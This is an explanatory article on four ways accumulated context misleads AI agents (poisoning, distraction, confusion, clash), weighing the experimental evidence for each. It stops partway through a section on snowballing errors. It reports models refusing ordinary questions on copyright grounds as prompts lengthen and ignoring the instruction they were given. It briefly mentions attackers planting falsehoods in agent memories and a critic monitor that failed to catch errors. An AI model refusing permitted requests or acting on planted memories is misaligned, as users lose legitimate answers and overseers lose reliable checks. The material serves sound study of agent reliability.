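# Context poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash in AI agents

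## What fills an agent's context and where the four terms come from

Context poisoning, context distraction, context confusion and context clash are four ways in which accumulated text can mislead an AI agent. The technology writer Drew Breunig proposed the terms as a set in June 2025, and people who build agents adopted them within weeks. Some of his evidence came from controlled tests, and some came from developers' descriptions of what one agent had done. Readers can't tell from the names which categories have experimental support and which rest mainly on observation, and much of the later writing that uses the terms omits this distinction.

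All four terms concern the context, which is all the text a language model receives for one response. *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, sorts this text into instructions (including tool descriptions), knowledge (such as facts and stored memories), and feedback from tools. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both what it receives and what it writes. By mid-2025, several models had windows of a million tokens.

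### The loop that makes a context grow

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, and a program called the harness carries it out. The model then receives the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a list containing general instructions, tool definitions, command permissions, any instructions the user has stored, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the list, and sends the whole list back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

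The list is the model's only record of earlier steps, so anything the model writes at one step, including guesses, is part of its input at the next. Labels show how much weight the model should give each item, and the model's own messages rank lowest, but no label marks a statement as true or false.

Consider a coding agent whose user asks it to repair a date parser that fails a test. All token counts here are illustrative.

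| Step | Tokens received | What the model writes | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | A command to run the tests | A log showing one failure |
| 2 | 10,000 | A request to open the parser file | The text of the file |
| 3 | 14,000 | "The bug is in the time-zone code", with an edit | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | 15,000 | A command to run the tests again | A second log with the same failure |
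| 5 | 18,000 | The next action | Its result |

Each call resends everything that came before, so the model processes 65,000 tokens over the five steps, although no single call starts with more than 18,000. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) lists this resending as one reason long agent runs become expensive.

Suppose the diagnosis at step 3 is wrong, and the fault is in a configuration file the agent has never opened. The sentence about the time-zone code is still in the context at steps 4 and 5, next to the test logs. The copy of the parser file in the context, from step 2, is also out of date, because step 3 changed only the file on disk.

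Harnesses have a practical reason to leave old text unchanged. A provider can reuse the computation from an earlier call only where the new input begins with exactly the same text, so Codex normally keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that if the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory instead of editing the earlier one. The context then contains two directories, one of them obsolete. The main exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces part of the history with a shorter summary. Codex does this automatically past a set limit, and according to LangChain, Anthropic's Claude Code does it at 95% of the context window. A summary can remove a stale file, but it can also preserve a wrong diagnosis and lose the test log that would have cast doubt on it.

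### Breunig's four definitions

Breunig named the four failures and gave examples of each in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, a post of 22 June 2025 also known as *How Long Contexts Fail*. Four days later, Breunig restated them as a list and proposed six remedies in *How to Fix Your Context*.

Context poisoning occurs when a hallucination (a statement the model has made up) or another error enters the context and the model then refers to it repeatedly. Despite the name, it doesn't require an attacker. A mistake that the agent makes once and never uses again is not poisoning. In the example, the wrong diagnosis counts as poisoning if the agent spends its next ten steps rewriting time-zone code.

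Context distraction occurs when the context grows so long that the model over-focuses on it and neglects what it learned in training. It is the only one of the four terms whose definition includes length. An agent 200 steps into the same repair might keep retrying edits from its history instead of using its general knowledge of programming and checking the configuration.

Context confusion occurs when the model uses superfluous content and gives a worse response because of it. For example, an agent repairing a parser might call a calendar tool because the tool's definition is in the opening 8,000 tokens. Context clash occurs when new information or tools conflict with something already in the context, as the edit at step 3 conflicts with the old copy of the file. Breunig calls clash a more problematic version of confusion because the unwanted material contradicts the rest of the context instead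 of just being irrelevant. The categories aren't sharply separated, and in his first post he explains his main example of clash as "Context Confusion".

He drew on quite different kinds of work. The technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models includes an appendix about an agent that plays Pokémon. Databricks, a data-platform company, had tested how correctly models answer as their contexts lengthen, most likely in the work published as *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard ranks models by how well they call tools, and the paper *Less is More* tested small models on GeoEngine, a benchmark with 46 tools. For clash, he relied on work by Microsoft and Salesforce researchers, who split single prompts across several messages.

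| Term | What Breunig cited | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Gemini 2.5 report | Developers' observations of one agent |
| Distraction | Gemini 2.5 report; Databricks study | Developers' observations of one agent; tests at several context lengths |
| Confusion | Berkeley leaderboard; *Less is More* | Tool-use benchmarks |
| Clash | Microsoft and Salesforce study | Comparison of whole and split prompts |

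Poisoning is the only category for which he cited no measurement.

### How the terms spread

In Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering*, an interview released in December 2025, Breunig recalled that the Pokémon appendix had led him to read about how contexts fail, and that his first post on the subject got almost no response. Then Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, took up the phrase "context engineering". People looked for something to read about it, and the programmer Simon Willison and others pointed them to Breunig's posts.

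Willison reprinted the four definitions in *How to Fix Your Context* on 29 June 2025. LangChain credited Breunig's list in its guide of 2 July and later published a code repository named after his second post. SourcePulse's catalogue page for the repository, *how_to_fix_your_context*, recorded 452 GitHub stars about three months after the repository appeared. Another set of LangChain examples, *Context Management with LangSmith Evaluations*, has notebooks that demonstrate confusion, distraction and poisoning, but not clash. The publisher O'Reilly reprinted both of Breunig's posts as a single article. Vendors later used the terms too. Splunk's *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Production* presents the four as patterns "that everyone building agents will eventually encounter".

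By 2026 the list was treated as a taxonomy. Vishnyakova calls it one, and sets the four failures beside her own five criteria for good context to describe how context breaks in practice. *What Survives Good Context* (2026), a development note from a team that runs several agents together, credits Breunig for vocabulary the team had used internally for months and classes one of its own results as context poisoning. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses the term differently, for contamination by distractors, aliases and position effects as the window grows. (A distractor is text that does not help with the task, though it may resemble text that does.) Breunig's scheme would class most of this contamination as confusion.

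Later accounts dropped some of the Gemini report's qualifications. The report describes a tendency in contexts well beyond 100,000 tokens and labels it anecdotal. Breunig quoted that label in both posts, but in the second he introduced the passage by writing that the team had "discovered" that anything beyond 100,000 tokens triggered the behaviour. In the O'Reilly version, his passage on summaries states that the context becomes distracting beyond 100,000 tokens, as if this held for agents in general. Vishnyakova refers to a "100,000-token threshold", and in the December interview Breunig remembered the figure as 200,000. None of these later statements cites a new measurement.

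Willison's summary also changed the framing by describing the four as common patterns for "context rot", a loose umbrella term for performance that worsens as the context grows. Neither of Breunig's two posts uses the term. The label ties all four failures to length, which three of the definitions do not mention. An online course lesson, *why short context fails*, teaches poisoning, confusion and clash as problems of short contexts too. In one of its cases, a customer asks a ticket platform's agent for a refund without mentioning that he bought the tickets from another fan. The agent assumes a direct purchase and tells him that he is eligible for a full refund, so the history contains a false assumption when the conversation has hardly begun.

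### Three kinds of evidence

Observed failures are the easiest evidence for a cause to collect, and the weakest. Someone reads the record of a run, finds where it went wrong and traces the fault to something in the context. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four fabrication incidents in an agent in production use. In all four, the model had written a fluent account around material that did not belong in its context, including captured error logs, old alerts left in the chat history, and summaries from earlier days that weren't labelled with their origin. Cases like these show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, and they suggest mechanisms worth testing. They don't show how often similar material sat in the context and did no harm, or whether the same run would have succeeded without it.

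A benchmark score does not by itself establish why an agent failed. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents tasks while controlling how far the context grows, so the decline it measures is an experimental result. Its list of failure modes, however, comes from reading trajectories, the full sequences of actions and observations in individual runs. In one trajectory, the agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. The error is visible in the record, but its cause is still a matter of interpretation.

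Researchers can also compare many runs to see whether agents fail more often when their contexts have a given feature. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) scores the quality of agents' contexts with a panel of jurors and presents the score as a leading indicator of reliability. Such a correlation may predict failures well, but it is incomplete evidence of cause, because hard tasks tend to produce both untidy contexts and failures, and an agent that is already failing fills its own context with errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a larger context may hold more out-of-date material from the code repository, so differences between long and short contexts may partly reflect how current the material is. It also warns that a harness may silently cut off long messages, which makes a fault in the harness look like a limit of the model.

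An experiment can avoid most of these difficulties by changing only the suspected cause in the context, keeping the model, task and harness the same, and repeating the runs enough to average out the randomness in the model's responses. *CogniLoad* (2025) provides reasoning puzzles that suit such experiments, because their length, intrinsic difficulty and density of distractors can be set separately. Experimenters still need to check what type of failure occurred. At a length setting of 250, Gemini 2.5 Flash hit its context limit in 280 of 350 samples, and an accuracy score alone would not have separated those cases from reasoning errors.

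*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) shows how an uncontrolled difference can mislead. On 50 hotel-expense tasks, GPT-5 with no context management reached a complete itemisation in only 8.0% of cases, and adding management appeared to bring a large gain. The authors attribute that gain to GPT-5's tendency to stall in a harness that allowed no interaction with a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not stall, reached 88.0% without any management.

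A researcher can insert a false statement into an agent's context and measure its effect, but this doesn't show how often agents write such statements on their own. Measuring that requires records of real runs.

### Why comparisons need equal length

Length is the easiest variable to change by accident, since almost anything an experimenter adds to a context also makes it longer. In an invented example, an agent solves 90% of its tasks with a clean context of 10,000 tokens, and 65% after a researcher adds 20,000 tokens of documents that contradict the originals. The contradictions, the added length, or both may have caused the 25-point drop. A third condition, with 20,000 tokens of documents that agree with the originals, helps separate the two effects. If the agent now solves 82%, the added length accounts for roughly 8 points and the contradictions for the other 17. The added text should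 go in the same place in both long conditions, because a passage's position can affect how a model uses it.

Each category needs a different kind of substitute for a fair comparison. For poisoning, the experimenter can replace the false statement with a true one of the same length, and for clash, a conflicting passage with a consistent one. Confusion is harder to test because neutral filler is itself superfluous text. The useful comparison is between kinds of irrelevant material, such as twenty surplus tools that resemble the right one and twenty that do not, with definitions of equal length. Distraction is harder still because length is part of its definition. The nearest available test is probably to fix the total number of tokens and vary the share taken up by the agent's own past actions, with reference documents making up the rest.

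## How much of the decline comes from length alone

An agent can fail more often on longer tasks without suffering from any of the four context failures. Each extra step gives it another chance to make an ordinary mistake, so the overall chance of a mistake rises even if no step is harder than the one before. A longer context may also lower a model's accuracy regardless of what the added text says. Evidence for poisoning, confusion or clash therefore has to show more failures than these two causes would produce. A general decline with length is not enough to establish distraction, because many causes could produce one.

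### Errors that compound

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, a task takes 100 steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It fails on nearly two tasks out of three even though nothing has gone wrong with its context and the hundredth step is as easy as the first.

If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. That probability drops below one half after log(0.5)/log(p) steps, rounded up.

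| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success is below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy per step. A context problem that lowered this accuracy from 99% to 98% would cut success over 100 steps from 37% to 13%. Slightly harder steps would have the same effect, so the final score alone doesn't reveal the cause.

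Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. The agent repairing a date parser can recover from a wrong edit because it reruns the tests, sees the same failure and gets another try. But a bad edit can also leave the code worse for every later step, and models tend to make more errors when their context shows their own earlier errors (self-conditioning). *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pⁿ as a null model, a baseline against which to compare agents, and doesn't claim that it describes how they behave.

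### The horizon residual

To find out whether an agent does worse than compounding predicts, Peng and colleagues propose dividing a task into stages, each with a clear test for success. The experimenter starts the agent at each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete, and multiplies the success rates to get a prediction for the whole task. The same agent then attempts the task from start to finish, many times over. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one:

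horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

If the agent in the example has a predicted success rate of 0.37 and an actual rate of 0.20, the residual is ln(0.37/0.20) = ln(1.85), or about 0.62. A residual of zero would mean compounding accounts for the whole decline. A positive residual means the agent did worse than predicted, here by a factor of 1.85. The residual can be negative, for instance if the agent recovers from mistakes that the prediction treats as fatal.

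Estimating the residual takes a lot of data. If the actual rate of 0.20 comes from 50 full runs, the standard error from those runs is about 0.28, using Peng and colleagues' approximation. A residual of 0.62 would then be barely distinguishable from zero, even before counting the uncertainty in the prediction.

Splitting the residual by stage can also help locate the problem. In a hypothetical case from the paper, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint, so its predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. It actually completes all four in 10% of runs, which gives a residual of 1.41. If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 to that total, the shortfall is largest at the third. The cause may still lie earlier, since damage from the first repair can stay hidden until the third.

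A positive residual may have a cause other than the context. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, consists of 100 chains of software bugs for an agent to fix in order. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code. Faulty code on disk would make the next bug harder to fix even for an agent with an empty context.

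The result also depends on what the agent sees at each checkpoint. If it starts every stage with a fresh context, any harm from accumulated text counts towards the residual. If the checkpoint includes the long history the agent would normally have by then, the stage scores already reflect that harm, and the residual may be close to zero even when the context is hurting the agent badly. The fresh start is the more useful baseline for testing whether context causes failures, and comparing the two baselines would be more useful still.

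Peng and colleagues compared nine earlier studies and found none that carried out their whole procedure. SWE-Milestone comes fairly close. Its agents scored roughly 80% or higher on software project milestones attempted separately, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38.03%. But the benchmark's developers did not multiply the separate scores along chains of dependent milestones, so it is unclear how much of the gap compounding explains.

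### Length when the model has found the evidence

The other rival explanation is easier to test, because an experimenter can lengthen a prompt without adding any steps. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting padding between the evidence (such as the description of a maths problem) and the question. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school maths problems (the GSM8K test set), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval).

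To check whether long prompts hurt accuracy simply because models fail to find the evidence, the researchers asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and question word for word, as a separate task from solving the problem. They counted any deviation as a failure. With essays as padding, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2%.

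Essays might still distract a model that has found the evidence, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, accuracy was at least 7 points lower on every task for both open models, and Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums. They also put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, so the distance between evidence and question can't be the whole explanation.

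In another test they masked the padding, so the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on other parts of the text) skipped the padding. The model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were 30,000 positions apart.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
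| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The content of the padding can't explain these drops. Du and colleagues connect them with earlier work that attributes such losses to models learning, in training, to treat positions in the input unevenly. However, Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked padding and only 19.4 with blank spaces, although masking should remove any slight distraction the spaces caused. A large masked gap in the input may itself cause difficulty, so the blank-space results are probably the safer guide to the effect of length.

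The stronger commercial models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on programming, 1.0 on multiple choice and nothing on the variable sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. Claude's multiple-choice score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, but this is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. Claude's published figures for variable sums and programming are also identical at every length, including the baseline, which looks like a copying error.

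As a remedy, the researchers had a model recite the evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone in a new, shorter prompt. On school maths problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without padding, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so recitation helps a little by itself, but most of the gain at 26,250 tokens seems to come from shortening the prompt.

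These were single questions, with no tools or earlier actions, so the size of the effect in an agent could be quite different. Even a drop in accuracy of one or two points, which looks negligible on a single question, could matter in an agent if it applied to each of 100 dependent steps, because the losses would compound.

### What Chroma varied besides length

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers more models, 18 in all, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma develops retrieval tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, but it published the code for its tests. Most of the tests hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and ask a question that the sentence answers. The researchers kept the needle and question the same and used haystacks of eight different lengths.

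Accuracy declined with length in every experiment, and declined faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The surrounding text was essays or scientific papers, so the decline could come from length or from the irrelevant prose. Chroma's basic condition can't separate these causes the way padding with blank spaces can.

The distractor conditions give more evidence about the effect of content. Chroma uses "distractor" only for text that is on the needle's topic but doesn't quite answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. In a distractor, the best tip came from a college professor and was to write every day. At each length, Chroma tested the models with the needle alone, with one distractor added, and with four.

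Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Four distractor sentences add almost nothing to a prompt of many thousands of tokens, so this is close to a test at equal length, and the extra failures must come mainly from the sentences' content. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. When the models failed, Claude models tended to state that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

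The harm from distractors grew as the prompts got longer, so the effect of contradictory or irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens may differ from its effect at 100,000. Any estimate of how much of a decline comes from length and how much from content therefore holds only at the length tested.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, which left its length and vocabulary unchanged. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on coherent essays. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a stray sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. They offer no firm explanation. Two contexts of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty even when they contain the same sentences.

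Work from 2026 also suggests that length interacts with what the context contains. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the context length fixed and varied the share made up of misleading documents. The relation between that share and the drop in performance was strongly nonlinear. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) reports that the effect of context length depends heavily on how the relevant facts are distributed through the text.

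Another comparison in Chroma's report resembles using a chat assistant with a long memory. Models answered 306 questions about past conversations, given either the full record (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. The full version is longer, but it also contains irrelevant and sometimes misleading material, and the model has to find the evidence as well as use it. The result is therefore a good reason to keep prompts short, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

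Chroma's simplest task isolates the effect of length better. The model had to copy a list of up to 10,000 repeated words, with one different word somewhere in it. There is nothing to look up and hardly anything to misunderstand, yet accuracy fell with length in all the model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced text that appeared nowhere in the input. However, the output grew along with the input, so longer lists also gave the model more chances to make a mistake, which may account for part of the decline. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and the size of the drop may well differ in models released since.

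### The Databricks study and the "distraction ceiling"

Breunig wrote that models have a "distraction ceiling", a length beyond which they start to misbehave, and cited Databricks for the claim that it lies around 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and lower for smaller models. The experiments date from 2024. Databricks' *LLMのロングコンテキストRAGパフォーマンス*, the Japanese version of a company post from August of that year, covers 13 models, and *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* extends the work to 20. Both concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages that may be relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. The researchers filled the prompt with more and more passages and scored the answers. These are some of the average scores for correctness:

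| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.8% | 67.2% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 58.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 52.3% | 48.5% | 38.3% | 15.0% |

The researchers reported that Llama 405B began to decline after 32,000 tokens, although its average score peaked at 16,000. Smaller models did not always decline earlier. Qwen 2 72B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama 405B, held its accuracy up to 64,000 tokens. GPT-4o showed no real decline within the range tested.

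Longer prompts in this study also contained more of the relevant documents. For questions about company finances, the share included in the prompt rose from 9.7% at 2,000 tokens to 91.6% at 96,000. This helps explain why most scores rise before they fall, and it means the turning point depends on the search system and the questions as well as the model. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the search had found all the relevant documents by 8,000 tokens, so any later decline must come from added length, added irrelevant text, or both.

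Databricks had GPT-4o sort the models' failures on Natural Questions into repeated content, random content, failure to follow the instruction, wrong answers and other failures. Llama 405B's failures were mostly wrong answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's refusals on copyright grounds rose from 3.7% of cases at 16,000 tokens to 49.5% at 64,000. Mixtral often repeated a single Chinese character. DBRX, Databricks' own model, tended to summarise the passages instead of answering the question, and its failures to follow the instruction rose from 5.2% at 8,000 tokens to 50.4% at 32,000.

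These results don't show a model relying too heavily on its history, because each model received one prompt with one question and had no earlier actions to repeat. The study also didn't test whether a model neglected what it had learned in training. A wrong answer from Llama 405B might mean that it followed an irrelevant passage instead of what it had learned, missed the right passage, or misread it, and the categories don't distinguish these cases.

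The summaries come closest to what Breunig calls distraction, and he mentions them in a footnote as a common failure. DBRX responded to the text in its prompt but did not follow the instruction, which was also part of its context. Databricks suspected that models had seen too few long examples during instruction-following training. The study is reasonable evidence that many models of 2024 answered less accurately from very long prompts, but calling this "distraction" implies a cause that the researchers did not test.

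### Step count against length

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tests the two explanations directly and concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context. It uses three kinds of task: keeping several account balances up to date, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. A program could check every answer exactly. Nine models received the same operations in three formats, with 2 to 32 operations per task.

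| Format | What the model receives | Change in log-odds of success when the steps double |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 |
| Padded | All instructions in a single turn | −0.40 |

Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural format and by half in the compressed format. Mittal argues that if long contexts were the problem, shortening them should have slowed the decline, but it made the decline steeper. He also warns developers against trimming an agent's history to save money.

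The compressed format removes information as well as tokens, which weakens the inference. A model may make errors because an earlier balance is missing from the prompt, even if the shorter prompt helps it in other ways. The padded format, despite its name, contains no padding and presents the same operations in one message. Du and colleagues added blank spaces while keeping the steps and the useful information the same, but neither format does this. Inserting blank text between the turns of the natural format would have been a much better test.

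Mittal used only the natural format, not all three, in his one task with a real agent loop, where a model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run on chains of 2 and 4 links, in 67% of runs on chains of 8 and in 27% on chains of 16. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% at 2 links to zero at 16. All the published success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per model and length. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the maximum success rate at 2 links, but his figures show seven, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 20% and Llama 3.2 1B at zero.

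Compounding fits much of his data. A curve of the form pⁿ described the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step also fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, whereas pⁿ assumes it stays constant. The scoring may explain part of that fall, because once an account balance is wrong, later balances that build on it are wrong too, even if the model does the remaining sums correctly.

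The study has a single author, its tasks are synthetic, and its models are mostly small or old. The three commercial ones are GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its projections for longer tasks don't follow from the method it describes. Mittal reports a mean accuracy per step of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100, but compounding 0.61 over 8 steps gives about 0.02. A success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps would require an accuracy of about 0.90 per step, and 0.24 at 100 steps would require about 0.986, so no single accuracy per step gives both projections.

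He may have projected each model separately and then averaged the results, instead of projecting the models' average accuracy. For example, if one agent has 99% accuracy per step and another has 23%, their mean accuracy is 61%. Their average success rate is about 46% at 8 steps and 18% at 100, and these rates are close to the published projections. The stronger agent accounts for almost all of that success, so the average would be a poor forecast for either agent.

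## Context poisoning and the persistence of false statements

A false statement poisons an agent's context when the model makes an error, the error goes into the context, and later steps rely on it. Controlled experiments support parts of this account. Several models that answered without written reasoning made more new errors when their context contained old ones, and a small model kept a planted false number in every run of one test. The evidence that agents poison their own contexts during real tasks is much weaker and comes mostly from people who read the records of failed or stalled runs.

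### From one error to a poisoned context

In the date-parser example, the wrong diagnosis at step 3 is a single hallucination until the model relies on it. At step 5 the model might still see the same failure in the second test log and drop the diagnosis. If it instead rewrites the time-zone conversion and records in its notes that the fix is half finished, it adds another false statement that depends on the diagnosis.

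The old diagnosis may not be what keeps the agent working on time zones. Given the same test log and a clean history, the same model might reach the same wrong diagnosis every time, in which case deleting the old one would change nothing. Breunig's definition covers both cases because it only requires repeated references to the error, but cleaning up the context would help only if the old diagnosis is the cause.

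Security researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which someone plants the falsehood on purpose, for example in an agent's stored memories, as in *Hidden in Memory* (2026).

### The Pokémon agent

The best-known case comes from the appendix to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes an agent that played the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

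Some of the context came directly from the game. The harness supplied selected data from the console's memory, partly overlaid with a screenshot, and a map of every tile the player had explored. The rest recorded the agent's own past. The harness stored each action, and every 100 turns it replaced the stored actions with a summary. Every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus others for matters such as exploration and contingency plans. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the agent's performance and tried to point out hallucinations.

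With this design, a false statement in the goals or summaries could outlast the events that produced it. A goal such as "find the item" is especially hard to recognise as a mistake because it presupposes that the item exists.

Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for an item that didn't exist in the game it was playing. In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to a thirsty guard. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard needs an item called TEA instead. At several points the agent tried to find the TEA or give it to the guard, and Google says it lost "many, many hours" this way.

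Google attributes this error to the model mixing up several generations of Pokémon games it knew from training. For a second run, the model was prompted to act as a player new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Multiple hallucinations from other games did not recur. Google concludes that the instruction worked at least partly, though it may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge in a few critical places. Two runs are too few to establish either effect.

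The TEA episode may therefore not be poisoning in the strict sense. A model that learned about TEA from the remakes during training could generate the false errand again after every summary, even if its context contained nothing false. Google discusses the episode under hallucinations and fixations. It uses "context poisoning" for an "especially egregious form" of the problem, in which misinformation about the game state has reached many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary.

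According to Google, such misinformation can take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model may pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, the model planned to enter and leave a house so that a guard blocking the way might move. Google also links poisoning to the agent's tendency to repeat past actions in very long contexts.

Another result was the "black-out" strategy, in which the model let all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to find its way out. This costs the player half their money and returns them to the nearest Pokémon Center. Google presents the strategy as a consequence of poisoning but doesn't identify the false statement behind it. A model might choose the same strategy without any false belief, because it undervalues the money.

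Google blames some of the fixations on goal-setting and on Guidance Gemini, the critic that was supposed to catch them. It doesn't explain how the critic made things worse, but the critic may have shared the agent's errors. It was another instance of Gemini, so it probably had the same mistaken memory of the remakes, and it read a context that already contained the false goals. If it approved of the search for TEA, its comment would have added another false statement for the agent to rely on. A critic that saw only game data, without the goals and summaries, would have been a more independent check.

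This evidence is all observational. Google gives no count of poisoning episodes, no rule for recognising one, and no comparison with runs that lacked the false statement. A long delay isn't a reliable sign of poisoning either. The agent was stuck on the game's Cycling Road for four hours, until it used the move Fly. It got stuck because the harness could not send button presses quickly enough, and nothing in the account suggests a poisoned context.

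A model can also play poorly while repeating a true statement. When the team's health was low, the model repeatedly brought up the need to heal or escape, and Google observed that its reasoning got worse at the same time. At times it stopped using its route-finding tool. The team's health really was low, so a false statement can't have caused the decline.

A video game would have allowed a much better test. The developer could have saved the game while the agent was chasing an impossible goal, then resumed from that save many times, sometimes with the goal in the context and sometimes with it removed. If the agent recovered sooner without the goal, the context would be at least part of the cause.

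*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of conversations in which a model's errors carry over into its later replies, in fields including maths, coding and creative writing. Some of the examples come from GPT-5.2. In each example, the error did not appear in a parallel conversation where the model was not given its earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the initial annotations, which a person reviewed and edited. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

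### Errors that lead to more errors

Researchers had studied a related problem before Google's report used the term. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues studied single answers, not agents, and found that a model that began with a wrong answer often justified it with further false claims, including some it could recognise as false when asked about them separately. A model writes one token at a time and reads what it has already written, so the wrong answer was already in its context when it began the explanation.

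Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how earlier errors affect later ones over many turns. They put a dictionary in each model's prompt, with 100 common five-letter words each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the dictionary and the words, it didn't need to plan or to know anything beyond simple arithmetic. In the main experiments, the models had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning.

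Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were each tested on 100 sequences. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of the sequences. If every turn were equally hard, that would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. In separate tests, the models remained almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while also looking up each value.

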